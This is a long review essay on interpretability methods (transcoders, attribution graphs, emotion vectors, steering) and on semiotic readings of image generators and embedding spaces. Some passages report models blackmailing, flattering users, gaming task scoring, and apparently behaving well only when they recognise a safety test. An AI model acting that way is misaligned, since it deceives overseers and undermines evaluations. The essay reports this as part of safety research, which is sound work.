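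Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

with the first sum over layers and the second over all features in all layers. The first part is again the error of the copy. The second is again a charge for using features, but the function tanh levels off near 1, so a strongly active feature costs hardly more than a moderately active one. The charge comes close to counting active features. Multiplying by ‖Wᵢ‖, the size of what feature i writes, closes a loophole, because otherwise training could shrink every feature value and enlarge the directions to match. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, had 30 million features.

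### Building an attribution graph

Researchers can replace the MLPs with the transcoder if it imitates them well enough. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model. They tested one for an 18-layer language model on prompts that the original model completed correctly but without great confidence. The replacement's most likely next word matched the original's on 50 per cent of them. That is a respectable score given that all the MLPs were replaced, but it is too low to make the replacement a reliable basis for explaining a particular answer.

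So Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected copy for each prompt. They run the original model, measure the transcoder's error at every layer and word, and add the missing amounts back in as "error nodes". They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others, and the scaling factors that keep activations to a standard size at their values from the original run. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output, but it is built to do so, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. They compare the copy to an approximation of a curve near one point, which matches the curve there but can drift away from it elsewhere.

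With these corrections, one feature's effect on another is simply the first feature's activation times a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of such effects. To take invented numbers, a "Texas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 adds 2 to the input of a "say Austin" feature, a "capital" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.4 adds 1.2, and an error node adds 0.3, for a total of 3.5. The "say Austin" feature becomes active if this total exceeds its threshold. An attribution graph shows each feature, input word, error node and possible output as a point, and each effect as an arrow.

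Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. The researchers prune it, keeping the points and arrows that most influence the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the points, and the graph explains only 20 per cent less of the behaviour. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows still remain. The researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes" and label each one, for example "Texas". *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post about speeding up this work, repeats an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours per prompt.

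At this stage the graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change the features in a group within that model, often by reversing the sign of their activations, and measure what happens to other features and to the output. The procedure fixes activations up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer will agree with the graph even if the graph is wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) points this out and treats changes in the model's output as the best evidence.

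### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it completed with "Austin". The model might have identified Texas first and then its capital, as a person who didn't know the answer by heart would, or it might have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin in training. The attribution graph had paths of both kinds. On one path, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". On the other, "Dallas" features promoted "Austin" directly.

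Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected those for "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" nearly unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. These results are hard to explain if the features play no causal role, because each suppression damaged the part of the answer one would expect from the feature's label.

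The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a similar graph, with "California" where "Texas" had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they tried other places, features for places other than US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly before the answer changed.

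The suppression results show that the model's answer also depended on the "capital" features. This counts against the objection that California features push the model towards "Sacramento" simply because the two words often occur together, with no reasoning about capitals in between. *ADAG* (2026) offers further evidence from another model, Llama 3.1 8B. Steering a cluster of features labelled "capital city first token" (deliberately changing its activations) changed the model's answer to the Dallas question to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4 per cent. This would be expected if the model still got from Dallas to Texas but no longer got from Texas to its capital.

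The same experiments also produced less tidy results. Steering the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" as the most likely answer, at 52.7 per cent, ahead of "Oklahoma" and "Atlanta". Either the model had other ways of getting to "Austin" or the steering was too weak to block this one. Steering many other clusters in the graph made almost no difference. In the original study, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value. This does more than remove the features, so the results don't quite show what would happen if they were merely absent.

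*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) addresses this problem and the possibility that Dallas was an unrepresentative example. It used 100 questions of the same form, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. An automatic procedure found a group of features for that step in 97 of the questions. In two of the other three, such features were present but ungrouped. Setting the group's activations to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely, even on questions the model had originally got wrong. The intermediate step is a regular part of the computation, at least for questions of this kind.

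### What the graphs leave out

Recalling a state and its capital is about as orderly a task as language models perform. Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight for about a quarter" of the prompts they tried, which is their own estimate and, they admit, difficult to quantify. They also say that their published cases are successes, and that even in these they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. They call the cases "existence proofs", which seems fair, because one clear case of a two-step computation proves that such computations happen, but not how often they do.

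Error nodes are one reason for the failures. An error node stands for whatever the transcoder failed to capture, so nobody can label it. It has arrows going out, because the missing amount affects later features, but none coming in, so nobody can follow the path further back. In a joint circuit-tracing review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from several organisations say that error nodes are sometimes so common that they block the important paths. They also count more than 7,000 graphs made with a public tool and say that several groups have reproduced many of the original findings, so the method works outside the company that invented it.

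A bigger omission is that the graph does not explain attention. It includes the information that attention carries from one word to another, but not why the model moved that information rather than something else. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a model is given the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, N, and completes the acronym with "DAG". The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it matters mainly by directing attention to the other words, an effect the method does not explain.

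Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a July 2025 method for explaining attention patterns through features and adding them to the graphs, so the gap is not permanent, but attention remains difficult to explain. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer, and found that a head's behavior on one narrow task rarely matches its behavior across text in general. For example, a head that seemed to select the answer in multiple-choice questions used the same selection mechanism on a much wider range of text.

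An attribution graph also covers only one prompt. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path that computed the last digit and others that estimated the size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. If the same pattern held, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6. It gave 91, and Ameisen and colleagues advise taking such interpretations "with a grain of salt". Suppressing the last-digit features still left most of the size estimate intact, so the experiment did distinguish the two kinds of path.

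The joint review calls these graphs "execution traces", meaning records of what the model did on one occasion rather than of its general method. There is evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition show separate features for different combinations of digits. According to the review, this is because training a transcoder preserves information but can "shatter" the shape in which the model stores it. Determining whether two such accounts conflict, and whether any experiment could show which is right, is a problem of identifiability.

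*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why it is difficult to learn what a model would do on every prompt by reading its weights directly, as one reads a computer program. Because features share a limited number of dimensions, strong connections can exist between features that are never active together. These connections look important in the weights but have no use in practice. The paper studies them in a model with a single layer, which suggests that a general account of a full-sized model is still far off.

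Several researchers now think replacement models may be unnecessary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise find that neurons are "concisely describable" and that one can predict when they will be active.

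Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the muddled neurons of InceptionV1, an image model that shaped much of the field's thinking. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds for large language models, researchers could trace the network's own parts instead of an imitation with an error term, although attention would be no easier to explain.

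### Emotion concepts that change behaviour

Some interventions do not use the graph. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) looks for directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion. To get one vector per emotion, the researchers averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average for all emotions, and then removed directions that also varied in emotionally neutral text.

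To test whether these vectors predicted the model's preferences, the researchers had it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74). To test whether the vectors also influenced the choices, the researchers added an emotion vector to the activations at the words describing half of the activities, leaving the other half unchanged. Adding "blissful" raised the scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, this means the model would choose an activity over a formerly equal rival about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile" added.

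The most persuasive result is that, across 35 emotions, the correlations measured without any intervention predicted the effects of the intervention well (r = 0.85). We would not expect this if the vectors were arbitrary directions that happened to disturb the model. However, the interventions were large, with each added vector half as long as a typical activation in that layer. The experiment therefore shows that these states can change the model's choices, but not how much they do so in an ordinary conversation.

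Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the vectors influence how often the model resorts to blackmail, flatters users or games the scoring of a task. They use the term "functional emotions" and say that these do not imply any subjective experience. *how emotions affect llms*, a commentary from Stanford's Luo Lab, notes that every component of such a model can be inspected, but how the components work together remains unclear. The study by Sofroniew and colleagues fits that description, since it identifies a cause and measures its effect but explains much less about the steps between them.

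### The pragmatic turn

A vector that changes behaviour can be useful long before anyone understands those steps. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and would instead choose practical problems in AI safety and measure its progress on them.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes an Anthropic experiment as one of the examples behind the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers took the model's activations for a prompt saying that it was in a test and subtracted those for a prompt saying that it was talking to a real user, which gave them a vector for being tested. When they removed this vector during the safety tests, the measured rate of misalignment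 rose from 0 to roughly 8 per cent, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In Nanda's assessment, years of work towards near-complete understanding contributed nothing to this result.

Nanda's team had also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders were useful for generating explanations that nobody had thought of. But when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler tools worked better, such as steering vectors and linear probes (small classifiers trained to recognise one concept in the activations).

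The team gave up on near-complete understanding as a goal, which seems to partly support the sceptics' view that the latent space can't be known. But its favourite example is an intervention on an internal state that measurably changed the output, which would be impossible without a causal path between them. The example is more awkward for anyone who equates tracing a behaviour with controlling it. Researchers can turn down a model's awareness of being tested without knowing how that awareness arises, just as people can turn down a radio without knowing how it works.

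Anthropic's team has since made a similar move. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks. It now gives priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models put less of their reasoning into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the text will miss more. Another reason is that models have caused real incidents, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Both reasons make it more urgent to study models' internal states, even though a complete account now seems less attainable.

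Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey the field and are cautious about whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. The main argument for looking inside a model is that tests of behaviour can miss one that deceives its testers. But Barez and colleagues say it is not clear that current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for such failures, and they list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks. Finding a deceptive mechanism in one graph would prove that it exists, but failing to find one would prove very little as long as most graphs give no satisfying insight and even the good ones leave out most of what the model does.

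## The semiotic case for reading a model through its outputs

Researchers need a model's internal numbers to patch activations or draw attribution graphs. Outsiders can't get these for Midjourney or DALL·E, two image generators whose makers sell access to the pictures but keep the models private. D'Armenio, Deliège and Dondero (2024), in *Semiotics of Machinic Co-Enunciation*, call the workings of these generators a black box because of industrial secrecy.

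Maria Giulia Dondero, a semiotician at the University of Liège, proposes to study generative AI through the pictures it produces. In *Enunciative Praxis and Enregisterment in the Domain of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she writes that the machine's logic is "partially concealed" from its users, so the analyst has to reconstruct it from the output. She hopes to recover at least part of that logic, which means she does not regard the latent space as unknowable.

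### From stored forms to new images

Dondero starts from Saussure's distinction between *langue*, the system of a language, and *parole*, what people say with it. The linguist Émile Benveniste studied enunciation, the act of using the system to produce an utterance. Later semioticians pointed out that the system is formed from what people have said before. They call the circulation between old utterances and new ones "enunciative praxis", and Jacques Fontanille divides it into four stages.

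One of Dondero's examples is Ghirlandaio's *Birth of the Baptist*, a Florentine painting of 1486–90. Most of the women in it stand still in heavy dresses, but a servant at the far right is moving, and her clothes seem to blow in the wind. Her figure comes from the nymphs of Greek and Roman art. Earlier artists had made the nymph a familiar form that others could draw on (virtualization). Ghirlandaio recalled it and had the skill to use it (actualization), and then painted it (realization). The resulting mixture of Christian and pagan styles could then return to the common stock of forms or drop out of use (potentialization). Dondero says Italy largely rejected this mixture, while mixed religious styles lasted a long time in Latin America.

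Dondero (2025), in *Semiotics of artificial intelligence*, proposes that a generator's latent space represents the first stage, the stock of available forms. Semioticians used to find this stock too abstract to test. Now that pictures and captions are lists of numbers, people can compare them, combine them and see what a given prompt brings out. The prompt actualizes some of the stored forms, and the picture realizes them. In her later article, she calls the pictures "general realizations", because Midjourney offers four by default and each is only one option. A picture becomes a full realization when someone selects it, for example for an exhibition.

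The comparison is helpful, but Dondero often writes as if the generator worked on a database of pictures. A trained model does not consult its training pictures, and Dondero herself notes that the link to particular pictures exists only during training. D'Armenio and colleagues say more carefully that training builds the stock and that the trained model also contains new combinations of the traits in its data. An oddity in a generated picture could therefore come from the training pictures, their captions or the way training combined them.

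### Van Gogh, Klee and a crowded Mona Lisa

Dondero and her colleagues asked Midjourney several times for a landscape in Van Gogh's style. She keeps all the pictures, not just the best ones, and treats them as samples from one region of what the model has learned. She looks for features that recur, such as a road that starts in the foreground, curved outlines, and round suns or moons. She calls this range of features a "regional style".

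Dondero next kept Van Gogh as the painter but changed the subject to portraits, and many of the generated faces had the brushwork of *The Starry Night*. Van Gogh himself varied his brushwork: *Orchard with Cypresses* has broken strokes of intersecting colours, while *Portrait of Madame Ginoux* has large areas of uniform colour. Dondero infers that the model has averaged Van Gogh's brushwork and applies the average to both landscapes and portraits. This is one of her more convincing results, because anyone can compare the generated pictures with Van Gogh's paintings.

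Dondero also keeps the subject the same and changes the painter, to Picasso, Klee or Gauguin. She attributes whatever stays the same to the model, as its "global style". But her two articles describe Midjourney's global style differently. The first likened it to American expressionist painting of the 1970s. The second, seven months later, described a mixture of photographic, graphic and realistic styles, with influences from animation, video games and East Asian comics. Her method cannot show whether Midjourney changed between the tests or she came to see similar pictures differently.

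Prompts that combine two artists are meant to reveal rules of composition. The media theorist Lev Manovich asked Midjourney for a painting by Malevich and Bosch, and another by Brueghel and Kandinsky. In both cases, the layout came from the abstract painter and the small figures from the other. Dondero finds this significant because art historians usually count Bosch and Brueghel as landscape painters too.

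Dondero's own team asked for "Mona Lisa in manneristic Pontormo style" and got a Mona Lisa surrounded by other people. She considers it evident that the model's Pontormo data consists of group scenes, or pictures labelled as such, rather than portraits. This claim is too strong, because a model could have learned from Pontormo's portraits, such as the well-known *Portrait of a Halberdier*, and still associate his name mainly with crowds. The word "manneristic" could also have produced the crowd by itself. Separate prompts for a Mona Lisa in Pontormo's style, a Mannerist Mona Lisa and a portrait by Pontormo would help distinguish these explanations.

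Dondero's finding that Midjourney imitates Van Gogh much more easily than Klee has a similar problem. She attributes the difference both to the countless shop products that carry Van Gogh's pictures and to his more distinctive and predictable brushstrokes. Either alone could explain it, and the generated images do not show how much each contributes.

### Three white lines

D'Armenio, Dondero and colleagues (2025) report a more systematic set of tests in *For a Semiotic Approach to Generative Image AI*, published in the journal *Semiotic Review* in April 2025. Computer scientists already score how well generated pictures fit their prompts, but D'Armenio and colleagues argue that such scores contain an unstated theory of composition. They turned explicit categories from the semiotics of painting into prompts. Some categories concern visual form: outlines, colours and positions in the frame.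 Others concern enunciation, meaning how a picture addresses its viewer and represents space, time and action.

To test outlines, they asked for "three vertical white lines on a black background". Two of Midjourney's first four pictures had three lines. They later repeated the prompt 50 times with each generator:

| Result | Midjourney 6 | DALL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Three vertical lines, with little or nothing added | 5 | 4 |
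| Three vertical lines, with unrequested effects | 28 | 4 |
| Only vertical lines, but the wrong number | 17 | 23 |
| Diagonal, horizontal or curved lines | 0 | 19 |

Midjourney drew three vertical lines in 33 pictures and DALL·E in 8. The Wilson method, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a 95 per cent range for the true success rate of 52 to 78 per cent for Midjourney and 8 to 29 per cent for DALL·E. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The first four Midjourney pictures alone would have given a range of 15 to 85 per cent, which rules out very little.

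Small batches also hide rare results. If one Midjourney picture in ten shows three plain lines, as in the larger sample, a batch of four will contain none of them with probability

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

Someone who looked at only one batch would therefore have a two-in-three chance of seeing no sign that Midjourney can draw three plain lines.

The 50-picture result fits poorly with the article's general conclusion that DALL·E gives users more control over composition. Most of the comparisons behind that conclusion set four Midjourney pictures against one from DALL·E. The only other prompt that the researchers repeated 50 times asked for two men fighting, with one of them looking at "us". Midjourney always drew the fight but consistently failed to make one man look at the viewer. DALL·E got everything right in 6 pictures, while in 34 the men were not yet touching. This is some evidence that DALL·E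 handles gazes better, but a success rate of 6 in 50 gives users little control.

The tests show a clear difference in style between Midjourney and DALL·E. Midjourney kept adding the texture of oil paint or a rough wall, and one picture of three red lines showed the edges of a canvas. When the researchers asked for a saturated yellow next to a desaturated yellow, two of the four pictures contained a woman's face. D'Armenio and colleagues call this tendency "aesthetic pressure". DALL·E's pictures were usually plainer, like illustrations in a textbook.

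The wording of a prompt could change the result substantially. When prompted for a man looking at "the spectator", Midjourney tended to add spectators to the picture, but when prompted for a man who directs his gaze "towards us", it drew him looking out at the viewer. Someone who had tried only the first prompt might have concluded that Midjourney could not show a person looking at the viewer.

In one case, Midjourney could draw a man picking up a glass but not a man picking up a xylophone. "Picking up" an instrument can also mean learning it, so the researchers tried a guitar as a control, and Midjourney drew that correctly. They concluded that the difficulty was the xylophone, not the verb. DALL·E drew the man playing the xylophone.

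Some of the variation comes from chance, because each picture starts from different random noise. Dondero counts this randomness among the agents that produce a picture, along with the prompt, the training data and the algorithms. She says measuring how much it contributes would require running the same prompt hundreds of times.

The researchers also draw conclusions about the generators' training captions and latent space from the failed images. Both generators often misplaced people relative to doors and mirrors, which suggests to the researchers that the training captions described scenes but said little about viewpoint. When they asked for a woman punching a man, Midjourney drew vague struggles, one of which looked like a dance. They suggest that gestures between people occupy a fairly specific area of the latent space, so that punching and dancing lie close together, but they say this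 remains to be verified. More pictures alone could not verify it, but one could measure the distance in an open model.

### Between the prompt and the picture

The researchers give another possible explanation for the dance in a note. Midjourney's rules forbid violent content, so the system may have automatically toned down the punch. The picture would then reflect the company's policy rather than how the model arranges gestures.

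In DALL·E 3, a language model rewrites each prompt before the image model receives it. D'Armenio and colleagues asked DALL·E for ten pictures of a "CEO giving a speech" and got ten women of various ethnicities. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion each produced ten white, middle-aged men. The researchers think that OpenAI, DALL·E's maker, had probably changed the prompt to counter a bias towards men. If they are right, anyone who tried to reconstruct the training data from DALL·E's pictures would wrongly conclude that it was full of female executives.

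They accept that outsiders can study only the whole system, including the rewriting, and not DALL·E's image model itself, and they restrict their conclusions to that system. This is a good reply for their descriptions of what users get, but it does not help with their conclusions about captions, because captions affect only one part of the system.

Users can at least obtain DALL·E's rewritten prompts along with the pictures. These would show, for example, whether the language model had included instructions for any of the diagonals and curves in the line test. Midjourney has not disclosed whether it rewrites prompts. The researchers also considered the free versions of Stable Diffusion, which people can run without a hidden rewriting step, but found their results relatively poor. For studying how a model works, however, being able to inspect it might matter more than the quality of its pictures.

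The systems also change, so people who repeat the prompts today may be studying a different one. The tests ran from September 2023 to February 2025 and used two versions of Midjourney. In March 2025, a month before the article appeared, OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 as the default image generator in ChatGPT.

It is also unclear whether another reader would classify the pictures in the same way. Two people will rarely disagree about the number of lines, but they may well disagree about whether a woman looks hesitant or whether a background has an "aesthetic" effect. The researchers reported such effects in 38 of the 50 Midjourney pictures of lines. Two readers who each applied the label to 38 pictures at random would still agree on about

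0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 0.64

or 64 per cent of the pictures. Agreement on 45 of the 50 would sound impressive, but Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance, would be about 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The article reports no comparison of this kind.

Knowing the prompt can also influence a reading. D'Armenio and colleagues admit that one picture of a person about to start a meal seems appropriate only to someone who knows the prompt. A simple remedy would be to hide the prompts and have other people guess whether each meal is about to begin or has just ended.

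### The augur and the coffee machine

Massimo Leone, a semiotician at the University of Turin, suspects that the black box is less mysterious than its makers suggest. *Semiotics of the black box* (Leone, 2024) compares a doctor, who reads a spot on the skin as a sign of the disease that caused it, with a Roman augur, who read the flight of birds as a sign of future events that could not have caused it. The augur needed robes and ritual to make this reading look like expertise.

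Leone finds both kinds of reading in a 2015 Google blog post, in which engineers ran image-recognition networks in reverse. They started from visual noise and altered it until a network recognised a given object. When the object was a dumbbell, the pictures also showed an arm, because the training photographs had shown people lifting dumbbells. Reading these pictures is closer to what the doctor does, since they exposed a mistake in what the network had learned. But the engineers also altered ordinary photographs, for instance filling clouds with things a network had learned to recognise. In Leone's view, these pictures were meant to amaze people and explained very little.

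Leone compares the dumbbell example to a mistake some Italians make in French. They take *huile* (oil) to be masculine, like the Italian *olio*. Nobody notices as long as they say *l'huile*, because the shortened article hides the gender. The mistake shows only when they say *un huile essentiel* instead of *une huile essentielle*. A network can likewise recognise dumbbells in ordinary photographs but fail on an unusual one. One well-chosen prompt may therefore reveal more than a thousand typical ones, but choosing it requires some idea of what the mistake might be.

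Leone, however, doubts that outputs are the best place to look. He compares this approach to analysing a cup of coffee to find out how a new coffee machine works, when one could examine the machine's design and the blend. He suspects that companies that withhold their systems' designs and then marvel at the outputs are presenting a trade secret as a mystery of nature. He grants that AI systems also produce effects that are still poorly understood. That concession matters because secrecy cannot explain why Stable Diffusion, whose weights are public, is still hard to understand.

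Leone has taken a much stronger position elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the coffee machine. In his work on latency, the hidden side of digital communication, he holds that generative AI rests on a latent space that is structurally unknowable. He argues that nobody can trace a meaning back to the system that produced it, so only semiotics can explore the space. He recommends a "subtle" way of reading, between the close study of one text and the statistical study of thousands, that looks for faint patterns in what the systems produce. He says that an instrument that could show how ChatGPT produces its sentences either doesn't exist or would cost too much to build. But an instrument that is too expensive is still possible, and activation patching already does a small part of what it would do.

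### Style without a mechanism

Hannes Bajohr, of the University of California, Berkeley, makes a weaker claim for outputs, which is easier to defend. In *Surface Reading LLMs* (2025), he observes that most critical writing about AI looks beneath the surface for hidden assumptions, biased data or the power of companies. He argues that the texts that models produce also deserve attention in their own right, because they are what people encounter and respond to. He calls this respect for the text as it appears "surface integrity". He wants people to study both the surface and what lies beneath it, and does not rank the surface higher.

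Bajohr agrees that engineers can explain mathematically how GPT-3, an early large language model, processes a text, but nobody can picture the process, which he calls an "intuition gap". People can still develop a feel for what such a model tends to write, much as surfers and sailors learn to anticipate waves without solving the equations of fluid dynamics. Being able to solve those equations does not teach a physicist to surf. Bajohr thinks readers of AI text need both kinds of knowledge.

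The media scholars Fabian Offert and Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal have criticised humanities scholars who judge a whole system by one striking answer. They call this an "n=1" reading and compare it to testing the fairness of a die with a single throw. They prefer large samples and benchmarks. Bajohr accepts that one sample is not enough but replies that this doesn't make reading samples wrong. People can read many outputs, from different contexts and states of the system, and gradually acquire what he calls "probabilistic intuition".

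He says they come to recognise a style. For example, he writes "delve into" and adds that this is how ChatGPT would put it. A single "delve" is almost no evidence of who wrote a letter, because people used the word long before chatbots did. But someone who has read hundreds of ChatGPT's answers may notice it together with other habits and suspect that a machine wrote the letter.

Bajohr says that such an intuition cannot reconstruct the rules behind a text and can only sketch tendencies and likelihoods. He therefore avoids the difficulties Dondero meets when she draws conclusions about training data from pictures, but he still has to show that the intuition is reliable. A sailor who misjudges the waves soon finds out, whereas someone who wrongly attributes a letter to ChatGPT may never find out. The intuition could be tested by asking readers to identify the sources of unlabelled texts, some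 written by people and others by several different models. A reader who regularly succeeded would have learned something real about each model's style, but would not know whether that style came from the training texts, later adjustments or instructions that the company adds to every conversation.

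## The semiotic case for reading the space itself as a system of signs

Scholars such as Bajohr and Dondero work from a model's outputs. Others start with the vectors inside the model and argue that these already behave like signs. If they are right, researchers could use semiotics to analyze the latent space directly, provided they can access the vectors.

### Sheep, mutton and a table of counts

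The argument begins with Saussure's idea that a sign gets its value from its relations to other signs. In the 1950s the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed the distributional hypothesis, that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. *What Large Language Models Know* (2024), an essay in the journal Critical AI, explains how to apply this hypothesis computationally. One moves a small window along a text, perhaps two words to either side of each word, and counts which words appear near each other.

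Suppose a small collection of English texts gives these (invented) counts:

| | near "field" | near "price" | near "gravy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| sheep | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| mutton | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| lamb | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Each row is a vector, and all three happen to have length 9. The cosine of the angle between two rows measures how similar they are:

cos(sheep, mutton) = (8·1 + 4·4 + 1·8) / (9·9) = 32/81 ≈ 0.40

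"Lamb", which English uses for both the animal and the meat, has a cosine of 0.81 with each of the others.

If English speakers gave up the word "mutton" and called the meat "sheep" too, as the French do with "mouton", the row for "sheep" would become (9, 8, 9), and its cosine with "lamb" would rise from 0.81 to 0.98. The animals and the row for "lamb" would be unchanged. The value of "sheep" would change because a neighbouring word had gone, as Saussure said it would.

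The table even reflects both relations that structuralists distinguish. *Deconstructing Word Embedding Models* (2019) describes them as concatenation, which joins words in a sequence, and substitution, which puts one word in another's place. The counts record concatenation, and the cosines estimate substitution.

Real word vectors come from far more text, which an algorithm compresses into a few hundred numbers per word. In one of Stanford's GloVe models, the closest words to "queen" include "princess", "lady", "Elizabeth" and "king". Rotating all the vectors together would change their coordinates but not the cosine between any two of them, so these similarities depend only on the relations between vectors.

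The match is looser for language models. *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (2021) lists three premises of linguistic structuralism: language is relational, coherent and static. A word table meets the static premise by giving each word a single vector. But a transformer computes different vectors for "lamb" in "the lamb grazed" and "the lamb needs gravy", so the vectors it computes for a sentence look more like Saussure's *parole* than his *langue*. *Language Models as Semiotic Machines* (2024) finds that building representations from context fits Saussure's view, though it stresses that large language models go well beyond simple word vectors.

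The parallel does not extend to the things words refer to. If every sheep died tomorrow and people went on writing as before, no count in the table would change. *What Large Language Models Know* attributes language models' falsehoods to this gap between words and things, and argues that even their true sentences are true only by accident.

That seems too strong. The essay notes that errors became rarer once people trained chatbots with feedback, and a person who marks an answer as false adds information that no table of co-occurrences contains. A model trained on text alone might also meet Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions for reference. The essay shows that nobody designed reference into these models, which doesn't prove that they lack it. But the distributional hypothesis can't prove that they have it either. As *Machines of Meaning* (2024) cautions, being able to model meaning from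 patterns of use does not imply that meaning consists solely of those patterns.

The table records differences between signs, but it also leaves out the situations in which people use them. When a parent says "come here, lamb" to a child, the window includes the neighbouring words but not the child. A cosine of 0.81 is not anyone's thought or reaction, so it cannot be a signified or an interpretant.

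### What changes in 768 dimensions

Saussure's idea works when each word is represented by three numbers. The computer scientist Ilya Levin (2026), in *Epistemology of Generative AI*, argues that meaning works differently when vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and that this difference explains what generative AI can do. He relies on four properties of high-dimensional spaces.

The first is concentration of measure. Take a vector with 768 coordinates, the size used in Google's early language model BERT-base, and draw each coordinate independently from a standard bell curve. The squared length is a sum of 768 squares, each with an average of 1 and a variance of 2, so it averages 768 with a spread (standard deviation) of √(2·768) ≈ 39. Taking the square root gives

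length ≈ √768 ≈ 27.7, with a spread of about 39/(2·27.7) ≈ 0.7

Nearly all such vectors end in a thin shell around the origin. In three dimensions the lengths vary far more in proportion.

The second property is near-orthogonality, the tendency of random directions to meet almost at right angles, as they do in the h-space. With 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a spread of about 0.036 around 0. Levin infers that directions are unrelated by default, so any clear alignment is a signal, "like a whisper in a perfectly quiet room".

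Together these two properties make random points almost equally far apart, at about √(2·768) ≈ 39.2, give or take 1. Levin concludes that distance stops carrying meaning and direction takes over. This doesn't follow. The law of cosines, which he uses himself, says

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2‖x‖‖y‖ cos θ

If all vectors have the same length √n, the right-hand side is 2n(1 − cos θ), so distance depends only on the cosine. Two related vectors with a cosine of 0.5 would lie 27.7 apart instead of 39.2, a difference of more than ten times the spread, which anyone measuring distances would notice at once. Distance and direction can rank pairs differently only if the vectors differ in length, and because of concentration of measure, they hardly do.

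The third property is the number of nearly independent directions, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Levin says that in 768 dimensions it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰. Whether it does depends on how close to independent the directions must be. If no pair may have a cosine above 0.1, a bound due to the mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein allows fewer than five trillion directions. The number is only certain to exceed 10⁸⁰ if pairs may have cosines as high as about 0.6, or angles as small as about 52 degrees, which few people would call nearly independent. Still, even a small fraction of a trillion directions would be plenty for the vocabulary of any language.

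Levin's fourth property concerns what fills the empty space described so far. According to the manifold hypothesis, meaningful data lie on or near a thin, smooth, curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, much as people live on the two-dimensional surface of a three-dimensional planet. On this view, training finds the surface, and nearby points on it have similar meanings.

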